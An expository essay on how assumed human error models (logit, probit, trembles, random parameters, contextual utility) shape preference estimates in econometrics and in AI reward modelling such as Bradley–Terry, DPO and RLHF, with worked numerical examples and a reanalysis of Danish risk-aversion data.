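# Choosing the human error model in preference learning: lessons from discrete choice econometrics

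## How noisy choices are turned into estimates of value

Preference learning means estimating what people value from the choices they make. Economists use it to forecast demand and to judge whether a policy would leave people better off. AI developers use it to train language models and other systems to behave as people want. Both have to account for inconsistency, because a person who faces the same question twice often gives two different answers. Strzalecki (2018), in *Mini-course on Stochastic Choice*, observes that such variability is typical of individual choices in both experiments and field data. If a shopper picks phone A over phone B seven times out of ten, we can't take every choice at face value, because that would mean she prefers A to B and also B to A. Estimating her values from her choices therefore requires an error model, which is an assumption about how observed choices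 depart from those the chooser's values alone would dictate.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economics and machine learning infer preferences from behaviour. In one of its examples, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax on new cars, then computed what would happen under other taxes. They had little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do, because Denmark has long had one of the highest such taxes in the world. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut carbon emissions. In a machine learning example, researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The Danish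 result is a welfare estimate, which is an inference from choices about how much better or worse off a change would make people. Both that estimate and the route model rest in part on an assumed error model.

### The random utility model

Most error models in both fields descend from the random utility model. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces it to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 while looking for laws of perception. Each option has a total value made of two parts:

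U₁ = v₁ + ε₁ and U₂ = v₂ + ε₂

Here v is the systematic part, which is what the option is worth to the person on the whole, and ε is a random part that takes a new value at each choice. The person picks the option with the higher total, so she picks option 1 whenever ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than the gap v₁ − v₂. The wider the gap between the two values of v, the less often she picks the option that is worth less to her. For a given gap, the distribution of the random parts determines how often this happens.

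The logit model assumes that the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Write d for the gap v₁ − v₂ and suppose for a moment that ε₁ equals x. Option 1 then wins if ε₂ is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − d)). Averaging this over all the values x that ε₁ might take gives

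∫ exp(−exp(−x − d)) · exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) dx

The substitution t = exp(−x) turns the integral into that of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) over all positive t, and the answer is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic curve, written F(d). If the random parts are σ times as large, the gap d becomes d/σ in the formula, where σ is the scale of the error.

Thurstone assumed normal errors. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, so the choice probability follows the cumulative normal curve, which gives the probit model. Any curve that turns a difference in value into a probability of choice is a link function. McFadden lists two more, one from the Cauchy distribution and one from the uniform distribution, which predicts no errors once the gap is wide enough. The logit and probit curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. With variances matched, a gap of 1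 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option under logit and 71% under probit. But at a gap of 6, the logit model predicts a wrong choice about once in 400 times, and the probit model about once in 2,100.

With more than two options, independent Gumbel errors make the probability of choosing option i equal to exp(vᵢ/σ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. McFadden showed that no other independent, identically distributed errors produce this formula. (He called the distribution Weibull, which now usually means a different one.) Under the formula, the odds between options 1 and 2 are exp((v₁ − v₂)/σ), regardless of which other options are on offer. Economists have argued ever since about this property, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce took it as an axiom in 1959 and derived the formula from it. Wise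 and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations", and the stock example is a commuter choosing between a car and a red bus when a blue bus joins the route.

Thurstone's model can describe either one person whose utilities fluctuate or a population of people with fixed but different utilities, each of whom chooses once. McFadden points out that the two are formally equivalent. He saw this as an advantage because it let economists use a psychologist's theory of noisy judgement without giving up the assumption that people are rational. But because of this equivalence, when each person answers only once, choice frequencies cannot show whether the variation comes from fluctuations within each person or differences between people.

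### The same formula in AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for training language models to give the answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. Next, human raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model is typically a copy of a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to get high scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to its original version.

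The error model enters when the developers train the reward model. For a prompt with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the training loss is

−log F(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

where r is the score. F is the logistic curve again. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a logit chooser would have answered as the rater did, and minimising its average over the data is maximum likelihood estimation of a binary logit model, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains. AI papers call the model Bradley–Terry, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It remains the default: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), from October, still presents it as the standard architecture for reward models.

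The assumption directly affects training because the slope of the loss is 1 − F(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), the probability that the current reward model assigns to the opposite answer. Answers to which the model already gives a high probability therefore barely change the scores, while a mistaken click on an obvious pair changes them about as much as any single comparison can.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model but keeps the logit likelihood. Rawat sets out the steps. The last stage of RLHF has an exact solution: the best language model gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for r gives

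r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

where π is the new model's probability for the response and π₀ the original's. The constant cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Developers can therefore put λ log(π/π₀) in place of the score in the loss above and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The quantity λ log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward. Rawat illustrates the substitution with a decision about whether to keep or replace an engine. The true rewards at low mileage are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing; the implicit rewards come out at 0.24 and −1.26. The levels are off by the same amount, and the gap of 1.5 is intact.

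When the evidence is a course of action, such as a driver's route, the logit model is called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person in situation s takes action a is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting well afterwards. AI papers usually write β for 1/σ and call it the rationality parameter. As σ approaches zero, the probability that the person takes the best action approaches one, and as σ grows, all actions become equally likely.

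Rawat and Rust describe two derivations of this formula. In economics, John Rust derived it in 1987 by adding a Gumbel shock to the reward of each action, a shock that the decision maker sees and the analyst does not. In machine learning, it follows from giving the agent a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its behaviour. Rawat and Rust find this bonus puzzling as a description of people, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random her own decision rule is. Both derivations give the same probabilities but interpret them differently. In Rust's version the person makes no mistakes, because the "error" is a part of her value that the analyst cannot see. A reader who takes the term "rationality parameter" literally will instead treat the same variation as the person's failure to get what she wants.

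### Value divided by scale

Pairwise choices determine only the ratio of the gap in value to the scale. With a gap of 1 and a scale of 1, the logit formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks the better option. Doubling the scale lowers the chance to 62%, and doubling the gap as well brings it back to 73%. A person with a gap of 1 and a scale of 1 therefore chooses with the same probabilities as a person with a gap of 2 and a scale of 2, and no number of further choices between the two options will distinguish them.

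The usual response is to set the scale to one, as Bierlaire does for estimation in *Choice with multiple alternatives*. AI developers do the same, mostly without comment. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry reward model by setting the logistic scale to one in a more general model. If the scale is the same for every person and every question, the convention is harmless because it only fixes the unit, like choosing metres over feet.

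Fixing the noise scale at one distorts the estimates when the true scale varies. Suppose raters judge computer code with a scale of 1 and poems with a scale of 2, and the better item is worth 1 more than the worse in both cases. A model that fixes the scale at one will estimate a gap of 1 for the code but 0.5 for the poems, so the raters' uncertainty about the poems will look like indifference. Error whose scale differs between people, questions or options is called heteroskedastic. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows formally for language models that multiplying the rewards and the noise scale for one prompt by the same positive number leaves every choice probability for that prompt unchanged.

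Choices also don't determine the zero point, since adding 100 to every value leaves the differences between values unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, within a fixed set of items, the logit model identifies values up to such a constant only if the comparisons connect all the items. If raters never compare items from different domains, the data provide no basis for comparing values across those domains.

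### Other places for the error

So far the error has been added to value, but it can also enter in other ways. A tremble is a fixed probability of choosing at random regardless of what the options are worth, as when a rater stops reading. The ε-greedy rule in reinforcement learning is similar, but its purpose is exploration. An agent takes the action it rates best except for a small fixed share of the time, when it tries another. In random parameter models, the preference itself can vary, so that a person's risk aversion, for example, differs from one choice to the next.

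These error models predict different behaviour when someone chooses between a certain £50 and a smaller certain sum. If error is added to the value of each option, she occasionally takes the smaller sum, and takes £40 more often than she would take £10. If she trembles, meaning that she sometimes chooses at random, she takes £40 as often as she would take £10. If only her risk aversion varies, she always takes the £50, because no degree of risk aversion makes less money better than more.

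### When the assumed error is wrong

Misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data, is close to certain for preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways people violate the Bradley–Terry model: they can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different raters can want different things. In 1982, the econometrician Halbert White gave the standard account of what an estimate means when the model behind it is false. Under general conditions, a maximum likelihood estimate still converges as data accumulate, but to a pseudo-true value, which brings the false model's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the real ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

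An example shows how far off the estimates can be. Someone values three holidays, A, B and C, at 10, 9 and 0. She knows which she prefers but answers one question in five at random, so she names the better of any two holidays 90% of the time. An analyst collects unlimited answers, equally many for each pair, and fits a logit model with the scale set to one. The estimated gaps between A and B and between B and C both converge to 1.63, although the true gaps are 1 and 9. More data will only make the analyst more confident of 1.63, and the estimates would have been the same had her values been 10, 1 and 0. The model's poor fit is a warning sign, since it predicts 84% for A over B and for B over C, and 96% for A over C, when the real figure is 90% for every pair. With only two holidays, the analyst would have had no such warning, because a logit model can fit any single percentage exactly.

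The analyst recovered the correct ranking of the options (ordinal recovery) but not how much better one option is than another (cardinal recovery). Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that in general the choices of a perfect maximiser reveal utility only ordinally, because any increasing transformation of her utility would lead to the same choices. The logit model also estimates differences in utility, using an assumed curve to convert how often people mistakenly choose the worse option into how much worse that option is. A different curve would give different estimates from the same choices.

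A ranking is enough to pick the best of a few responses. A welfare estimate also needs the sizes of the differences in value, because it weighs one person's gain against another's loss or against a cost. The last stage of RLHF needs them too, because it trades reward against a penalty. So does an assistance agent, which is uncertain what a person values and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. To decide whether to act now or ask first, the agent has to weigh how bad a wrong guess would be.

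### Six views and three questions

Economists and AI researchers have drawn quite different conclusions about which error model to use. Six views cover most of the ground:

- The logit model is good enough, because it is simple to estimate and gets the things that matter roughly right.
- The error must enter in the right place and at the right size, which a single added error of constant scale does not ensure.
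- Differences between people must be modelled, since much of what looks like noise in pooled data is disagreement.
- The error distribution should be left unspecified, so that no conclusion hangs on the shape of a curve that nobody has observed.
- Mistakes are systematic, and the model should describe them as the biases they are.
- Choices alone cannot separate error from preference, so any estimate needs some other evidence or an assumption that choices cannot check.

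Defenders of different error models disagree more about three questions of fact than about the mathematics: whether the kind of data people actually collect can distinguish one error model from another, how much a wrong model distorts welfare estimates, and how much it misleads an agent that acts on people's behalf.

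## The view that the logit model is good enough

People who use the logit model defend it on practical grounds, and few of them believe that human errors follow a Gumbel distribution. The formula follows from fairly mild assumptions about choice, and when those assumptions fail, the model often gets wrong only things its users don't need.

### Premises that lead to the formula

Luce derives the logit formula from choice probabilities and the IIA axiom alone, without any error terms. Let v(x) be the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over a fixed reference option z. By the axiom, those odds are the same in every set that contains both, so the chance of choosing x is always proportional to exp(v(x)). Dividing by the sum over the available options gives the logit formula. For pairs, the axiom means that odds multiply, so someone who picks A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1 must pick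 A over C at 6 to 1.

McFadden's result that only Gumbel errors produce the logit formula depends on people choosing from more than two options. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that if people only choose from pairs, a few other distributions ("not at all appealing", in Yellott's words) also produce it, because the difference between two errors drawn from them follows the logistic curve too. Choices from sets of three are enough to rule out these distributions. Reward models usually learn from pairs, so a developer can use the logistic curve without assuming that the errors are Gumbel.

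Yellott also showed that a weaker premise than Luce's leads to the same model. If someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, her chance of choosing coffee should not change. Among models with independent errors, only the Gumbel version guarantees this. The chance that k Gumbel draws all fall below x is exp(−k · exp(−x)), which is the original distribution shifted up by log k. The distribution for the best cup therefore shifts by the same amount for every drink, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The premise is hard to reject, but the conclusion also depends on giving every identical cup its own independent error, which is the same difficulty that the red and blue buses raise. If all the cups of each drink shared one error, any error distribution would satisfy the premise.

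Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, saw no clear economic or psychological reason for errors to have this distribution, and instead derived the formula by assuming that gathering information reduces utility. Their decision maker has prior beliefs about what the options are worth and can learn more before choosing, but she loses λ units of utility for each unit of uncertainty she removes, as measured by entropy. This amounts to losing a fixed amount of utility per yes-or-no question, and she decides what to ask and when to stop.

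Write Pᵢ(v) for the probability that she chooses option i when the true values are v, and Pᵢ⁰ for the average of that probability over everything she thought possible beforehand. Raising Pᵢ(v) slightly brings her vᵢ and costs her λ log(Pᵢ(v)/Pᵢ⁰) in extra attention. At the optimum the net gain must be the same for every option she might choose, since otherwise she could do better by shifting probability between them. Solving for Pᵢ(v) gives

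Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/λ)

This is a logit model with scale λ and an extra weight on each option. The options are exchangeable in her prior beliefs if swapping their labels wouldn't change what she expects of them. In that case, the weights cancel and leave the plain logit formula, whatever other features the prior has.

The result suits preference learning well because a rater with limited patience who faces two unlabelled answers resembles the decision maker in Matějka and McKay's model. When more is at stake, she reads more carefully and makes fewer mistakes. The model also handles the red bus/blue bus problem, because someone who knows in advance that two options are duplicates ignores one of them.

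But exchangeability can easily fail. Suppose a rater expects longer answers to be better and, averaged over what she might find on reading, picks the longer one 70% of the time. Her log odds then contain an extra log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of the longer answer. An analyst who fits the plain formula with the scale set to one will overestimate the value of longer answers by 0.85 units. Matějka and McKay also acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the entropy cost. And costly attention is a good reason to expect the logistic shape but a poor reason to expect a constant scale, because if a person has a fixed budget of attention for each choice, λ becomes the value of a little more attention to that choice, which can differ from one question to the next.

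### What survives a wrong curve

Different error models often fit choices between two options about equally well. Yellott cites a large body of pair comparisons that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in 1969. The logit model, the normal model and Dawkins's own threshold model all fitted these data very well and made nearly identical predictions. But a model can predict choices well and still estimate values badly, so defending the logit model also requires an argument about how the wrong error model affects the coefficients.

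Analysts usually let an option's value depend on its features, such as the fare and travel time of a train, instead of estimating a separate value for every option. Let x be the differences in features between two options and β·x the resulting gap in value, where β holds the true coefficients. Suppose the person chooses the first option with probability G(β·x), and the analyst wrongly assumes that G is the logistic curve. Maximum likelihood then converges to pseudo-true coefficients, which Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, calls "least false". These coefficients minimise an average distance over the comparisons in the data, so they can depend on which comparisons the analyst collected.

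In 1983 the econometrician Paul Ruud gave conditions under which the least false coefficients are still proportional to the true ones. Li and Duan extended the result in 1989, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, to a wide class of estimators and to any true curve. Proportionality is useful because it preserves the ratios between coefficients. For example, the ratio of a commuter's coefficient on travel time to her coefficient on the fare is the amount she would pay to save a minute, and it stays the same when both coefficients are multiplied by the same number.

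Park and Weisberg (1995) give a short version of the proof in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*. It starts with any candidate coefficients c.

1. Sort the comparisons into groups with the same true gap, t = β·x. The features affect the choice only through t, so within a group any variation in c·x is unrelated to what people chose.
2. The logit loss is a convex function of c·x. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every c·x in a group by the group's average cannot raise the expected loss.
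3. Suppose that this average is proportional to t, say kt, with the same k for every group. The replacement then gives exactly the fit that the coefficients kβ would give.

For every candidate, then, some multiple of β fits at least as well, so the best fit is a multiple of β. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of G, which affects only the size of k.

The third step relies on the condition on the features, which is that among comparisons with the same true gap, the average of any other linear combination of the features must be a linear function of that gap. Normally distributed features satisfy this condition, as do features with any other elliptical distribution, meaning one whose contours of equal density are ellipses. Li and Duan also require a convex loss, which logit has, and an expected loss that reaches a proper minimum.

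Without the condition, a logit model can get the ratio of the weights wrong. Suppose raters care about the accuracy and brevity of answers, with true weights of 3 and 1, and the difference between their errors is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The two answers in each comparison differ by one step in either accuracy or brevity, never both. Raters choose the more accurate answer 99.87% of the time and the briefer one 84% of the time. A logit model turns these figures into weights of 6.61 and 1.67, a ratio of about 4 to 1 instead of the true 3 to 1. The condition fails because a gap of 1 always comes from brevity. The average difference in accuracy at that gap is therefore zero, but the condition requires it to be a third of the one-step difference at a gap of 3.

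This error can reverse a ranking. An answer that is 3.5 steps briefer and one step less accurate is truly better by 0.5, but the fitted model scores it as worse by 0.77. If the feature differences had been normally distributed, the same wrong curve would have given the right ratio.

Opinions differ on how often the condition holds. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, quotes Ruud's own admission that his assumption is "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Park and Weisberg expected it to hold at least approximately in many problems. Yet when they simulated skewed (exponential) features with coefficients of 1 and −1, the estimated direction was off by 26 degrees on average. That was a harsher test than confusing logit with probit, because they fitted a straight line to a quadratic relationship. For a neural reward model the theorem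 offers less comfort. Such a model is linear only in its last layer, training itself shapes the features that reach this layer, and nothing makes their distribution elliptical. (A separate group of robustness theorems covers inverse reinforcement learning, where the evidence is a course of action.)

Cramer's simulations are more encouraging. He generated choices from two features with true coefficients of 1, gave the errors various distributions with the same variance, and fitted a logit model each time. Normal errors lowered the estimated coefficient to 0.96, and errors that could take only two values lowered it to 0.84. The estimated average effect of the feature on the choice probability barely changed, from 0.128 with logistic errors to 0.126 with normal errors and 0.121 with two-valued errors. However, both features were normally distributed, and the theorem already guarantees the direction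 in that case. Cramer also used real data on bank loans. The data clearly did not support the logit model, but the model classified new loans almost as well as a more suitable one did.

The sign of a coefficient is even more reliable. In *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, Guggisberg (2018) proved that a wrongly specified logit model recovers the sign under easily satisfied conditions, although it usually gets the size wrong. In one of his simulations, the error scale differed strongly between people, and the model estimated true coefficients of −2 and 1 as −0.86 and 0.63. The signs were right, but the unmodelled differences between people had shrunk the ratio of the coefficients' sizes from 2 to 1.4.

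### When a ranking is all that is needed

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, made the best-known argument that reward models need very little from their error model. Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several responses. For this purpose it is enough that the learned reward r̂ puts any two responses in the same order as the true reward r:

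(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)) · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) > 0

Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has it, however badly it distorts the gaps.

They assume only that a rater picks the better response with a probability between one half and one, and that this probability rises with the gap in true reward. Logit and probit are special cases. If raters do better than chance on a pair, the true order agrees with more of their answers than the reverse order does. A sufficiently flexible model that maximises agreement with unlimited data will therefore find the true order, whatever the exact relationship between the reward gap and the probability.

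The logit model has this property too if the comparisons are balanced. When it is fitted by maximum likelihood, the number of wins it predicts for each option equals the option's actual number of wins. If every option meets every other equally often, better options win more often and so get higher scores, even when the curve is wrong. Chatbot leaderboards are reasonably close to balanced. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, however, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so its score depends on what the reward model has learned from the features of other responses. The example of accuracy and brevity showed how a wrong curve can then make the ranking wrong.

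Sun and colleagues prove a bound for imperfect models, but it is too loose to settle the question. If the learned order agrees with a share 1 − δε of the raters' answers, with ε below 0.15, then it agrees with the true order on a share of at least 1 − 4ε − δ − κ, where κ is the share of pairs on which raters fall short of a high standard of accuracy. Even with κ at zero, this lower bound exceeds 50% only if the model matches more than 98.4% of the raters' answers. No model can be expected to do that on new data when raters are wrong 5% of the time.

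The experiments are more informative. Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model with a cruder method that treats each response separately, trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether it won, and uses the classifier's log odds as the reward. They ran more than 12,000 training set-ups with six language models and two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters, with enough added noise to make between 5% and 38% of them wrong. To test a learned reward, they generated 500 responses to each prompt, picked the one with the highest learned reward, and scored it with the reward model that had supplied the labels. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when the labels were noisier.

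The added noise followed the logistic curve, so Bradley–Terry had the right error model in every experiment, yet it often did worse than a method that does not try to get the comparison probabilities right. This suggests that having the right curve helps little when the task is to pick a winner. None of these experiments included a wrong curve, so they do not show what effect one would have had. Choosing the best of 500 also depends only on the order of the scores, so the test could not have detected distortions in the gaps between them.

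### When the size of the reward matters

RLHF usually depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Because of its drift penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), where λ is now the strength of that penalty. If λ is 1 and three responses start out equally likely, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead the trained model to give the best response 67% of the time. Raising the top reward to 4 keeps the order the same but increases that figure to 94%. Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that a wrong link function can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (November 2026) notes that a policy's estimated value can also be biased if it is calculated from Bradley–Terry scores and the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

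Defenders of the default can partly answer this objection. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, and developers tune λ anyway. If the wrong curve only multiplies all the reward gaps by a common factor, as it does the coefficients under Li and Duan's condition, tuning can correct the error. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, also removes differences in scale between prompts by rescaling the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt.

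Neither remedy helps when the distortion is uneven. The careless chooser described earlier valued three holidays at 10, 9 and 0, and the logit model ranked them correctly but estimated two equal gaps of 1.63. Suppose a system recommends holidays under the same kind of penalty, with λ at one and all three equally likely at the start. With the true values, it would recommend the worthless holiday about once in 30,000 times and the second holiday, which is nearly as good as the first, 27% of the time. With the estimated values, it recommends them 3% and 16% of the time. Lowering λ until the worthless holiday is as rare as it would be with the true values cuts recommendations of the second holiday to under 1%.

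The size of the estimated gap between responses is also a problem when raters are unanimous. If everyone prefers one response to another, the logit loss keeps falling as the estimated gap grows, so the likelihood sets no upper limit on it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes how identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, deals with this by replacing the logit loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap. Sun and colleagues claim only that order is sufficient for optimisation by sampling and similar tasks. They chose best-of-500 selection partly because reinforcement learning in every set-up would have taken too many resources.

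### What published recipes use

Reward-model research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the logistic curve and changed other things. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026), the Bradley–Terry loss remains a standard component of reward models that output a score, and much of the research on them has gone into better data and modelling frameworks. The main alternative is the generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving a verdict. Several 2025 versions, such as RM-R1 and J1, use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning in these critiques.

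Generative preference models can keep the logit assumption. The method in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains a model to reason in words and then judge a response. Preference data do not include the reasoning, so the method averages over the reasoning the model might produce and maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the result. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* compares seven methods for training the language model itself and lists four of them, including DPO and GRPO, under Bradley–Terry. The exceptions include IPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which takes its loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

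Benchmark results give developers little reason to switch. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes scores for two 27-billion-parameter reward models from DeepSeek, one Bradley–Terry and one generative. They averaged 64.3 and 64.5 respectively on three benchmarks, excluding a fourth with known data contamination. The paper's own method, which learns a probability distribution over quality ratings for each response, reached 68.5, but it used a larger model built on a different base, so the change of error model may not explain the gain. These benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model scores the right response higher, so a model that ranked responses correctly but badly misestimated how much better one was than another could score just as well.

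## The view that the error must enter in the right place and at the right size

Economists who study choices between gambles usually want to estimate a number, such as a person's risk aversion, so ranking the options correctly is not enough. Some of them argue that the usual practice of adding an error of constant size to each option's value can badly distort this estimate, and that replacing the Gumbel distribution with another doesn't help. They care more about what the error is added to and whether its size varies between people or questions.

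### Four models of one gamble

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. The alternative is $5 for certain. Under expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the utility of money they use a standard function with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

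u(m) = m^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω)

Here m is an amount of money and ω is the person's risk aversion. (At ω = 1 the function is log m.) Someone with ω = 0 cares only about the average payout and so prefers the gamble, which pays $6.90 on average. Anyone with ω above about 0.19 prefers the $5.

An error model adds a prediction of how often someone with a given ω will take the gamble. V(G) and V(S) are the expected utilities of the gamble and the sure $5, F is the logistic curve and σ is the scale. If her only errors are trembles, in a share κ of cases, she takes the gamble with probability 1 − κ/2 when ω is below 0.19 and κ/2 when it is above.

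The standard model adds an error to the expected utility of each option:

P(gamble) = F((V(G) − V(S)) / σ)

Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, proposes an alternative called contextual utility. It assumes that people judge a difference in utility relative to the distance between the best and worst outcomes in front of them, which here are $60 and $1:

P(gamble) = F((V(G) − V(S)) / (σ · (u(60) − u(1))))

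In a random parameter model, her risk aversion at each choice equals ω plus a random amount, and she makes no further error. She gambles whenever her risk aversion at that moment is below 0.19. If the fluctuations are logistic with scale σ, this gives

P(gamble) = F((0.19 − ω) / σ)

The table shows how often each model predicts that she will gamble.

| Model | ω = 0 | ω = 0.75 | ω = 2 | ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
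| Tremble (κ = 0.1) | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Error added to utility (σ = 1) | 87% | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Contextual utility (σ = 0.25) | 53% | 33% | 5% | 3% |
| Random parameter (σ = 1) | 55% | 36% | 14% | 1% |

The scale has different units in each model, so only the direction of change within a row is meaningful. When the error is added to utility, raising risk aversion from 0.75 to 2 makes her more likely to gamble.

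### Why more risk aversion can look like less

The odd result comes from the unit in which the CRRA function measures utility. The function's slope at $1 is always 1, and it falls faster with money when ω is higher. The difference in utility between $1 and $5 is therefore 1.98 when ω is 0.75, 0.80 when ω is 2, and 0.25 when ω is 5. The utility advantage of the sure $5 over the gamble shrinks too, from 1.27 at ω = 0.75 to 0.70 at ω = 2, while the error stays the same size. At very high risk aversion, the advantage almost disappears and the model predicts that people choose each option about half the time.

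Measured in money, her preference for the $5 becomes stronger as ω rises. She would swap the gamble for a sure $1.93 when ω is 0.75, and for a sure $1.11 when ω is 2. Her preferences do not determine the unit of utility, because multiplying u by any positive number, even one that depends on ω, leaves her ranking of gambles unchanged. An analyst who holds the error scale constant is therefore holding it constant in a unit that changes with ω, the parameter being estimated.

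Contextual utility avoids the problem because any such multiplier cancels when one difference in utility is divided by another. On the utility scale from $1 to $60, $5 is 7% of the way up when ω = 0, 28% when ω = 0.75 and 81% when ω = 2. The economist John Pratt proved that this position always rises with risk aversion. In the random parameter model, the size of a utility difference never matters, only its sign.

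Wilcox showed the problem for the logit model and for pairs of gambles that share the same three possible outcomes and have equal average payouts. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that it arises for any two gambles where people with low risk aversion prefer one and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. If the analyst adds independent, identically distributed errors of any shape to CRRA utility, there is a turning point beyond which more risk-averse people are more likely to take the riskier gamble. The same holds for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the other common utility function. In the example, the turning point is 0.75. Larger stakes make the problem worse under CRRA. Scaling up every payoff by the same factor changes nobody's preference between the two options, but it moves the turning point down towards 0.19, the level at which a person is indifferent.

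This causes two problems for estimation. First, two levels of risk aversion can produce the same behaviour. Someone with ω = 0.32 takes the gamble 33% of the time, and so does someone with ω = 2. Second, with σ fixed at one, no value of ω brings the predicted chance of gambling below 22%. Maximum likelihood therefore assigns an ω of 0.75 to a person who always takes the $5, even if she is far more risk-averse.

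Contextual utility solves these problems for the three-outcome pairs that Wilcox studied, but Apesteguia and Ballester point out that it can fail when there are more outcomes. It still works in one common experimental design, where the riskier gamble has only two outcomes, the best and worst in the pair. The riskier gamble then keeps a fixed position in the range while each outcome of the safer one moves up as ω rises. Oddly, the model also implies that adding a remote chance of a huge prize to one gamble widens the range, so that every other difference between the two gambles has less effect on the choice. Wilcox accepts this kind of dependence on context in exchange for a consistent meaning of "more risk averse", and reports that the model also predicts well in one well-known data set.

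### The Danish data

To see whether this matters in practice, Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed a field experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, in which 253 Danish adults made 7,928 choices, each between two gambles. In one pair, the first gamble paid 3,850 or 100 kroner and the second paid 2,000 or 1,600 kroner, with the same chance of the higher amount in both. In 23 of the 36 pairs where neither gamble was better at every level of risk aversion, the turning point was below 0.75, which is within the range of ordinary estimates.

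They fitted two models to the pooled choices of all subjects, both with CRRA utility and a tremble. Estimated risk aversion was 0.66 with error added to utility and 0.75 with random risk aversion, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.07 to 0.13. They also ranked the subjects by how often each chose the safer gamble. For the most cautious fifth, the estimates were 1.46 with error added to utility and 1.87 with random risk aversion. Someone with risk aversion of 1.46 would accept as little as about 310 kroner in place of an even chance of 3,850 or 100 kroner, while someone at 1.87 would accept about 210.

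The estimated scales help explain the gap. In the random parameter model, the precision 1/σ was about 2.5 for the whole sample and 2.7 for the most cautious fifth. In the model with error added to utility, it rose from 0.28 to 129. This rise is much more likely to come from tiny utility differences in CRRA units, which the estimated error shrank to match, than from cautious people being hundreds of times more precise than everyone else. When Apesteguia and Ballester held the precision in each model at its whole-sample value, the estimates for the cautious fifth were 0.71 and 1.92, so letting the scale adjust had removed most, but not all, of the distortion.

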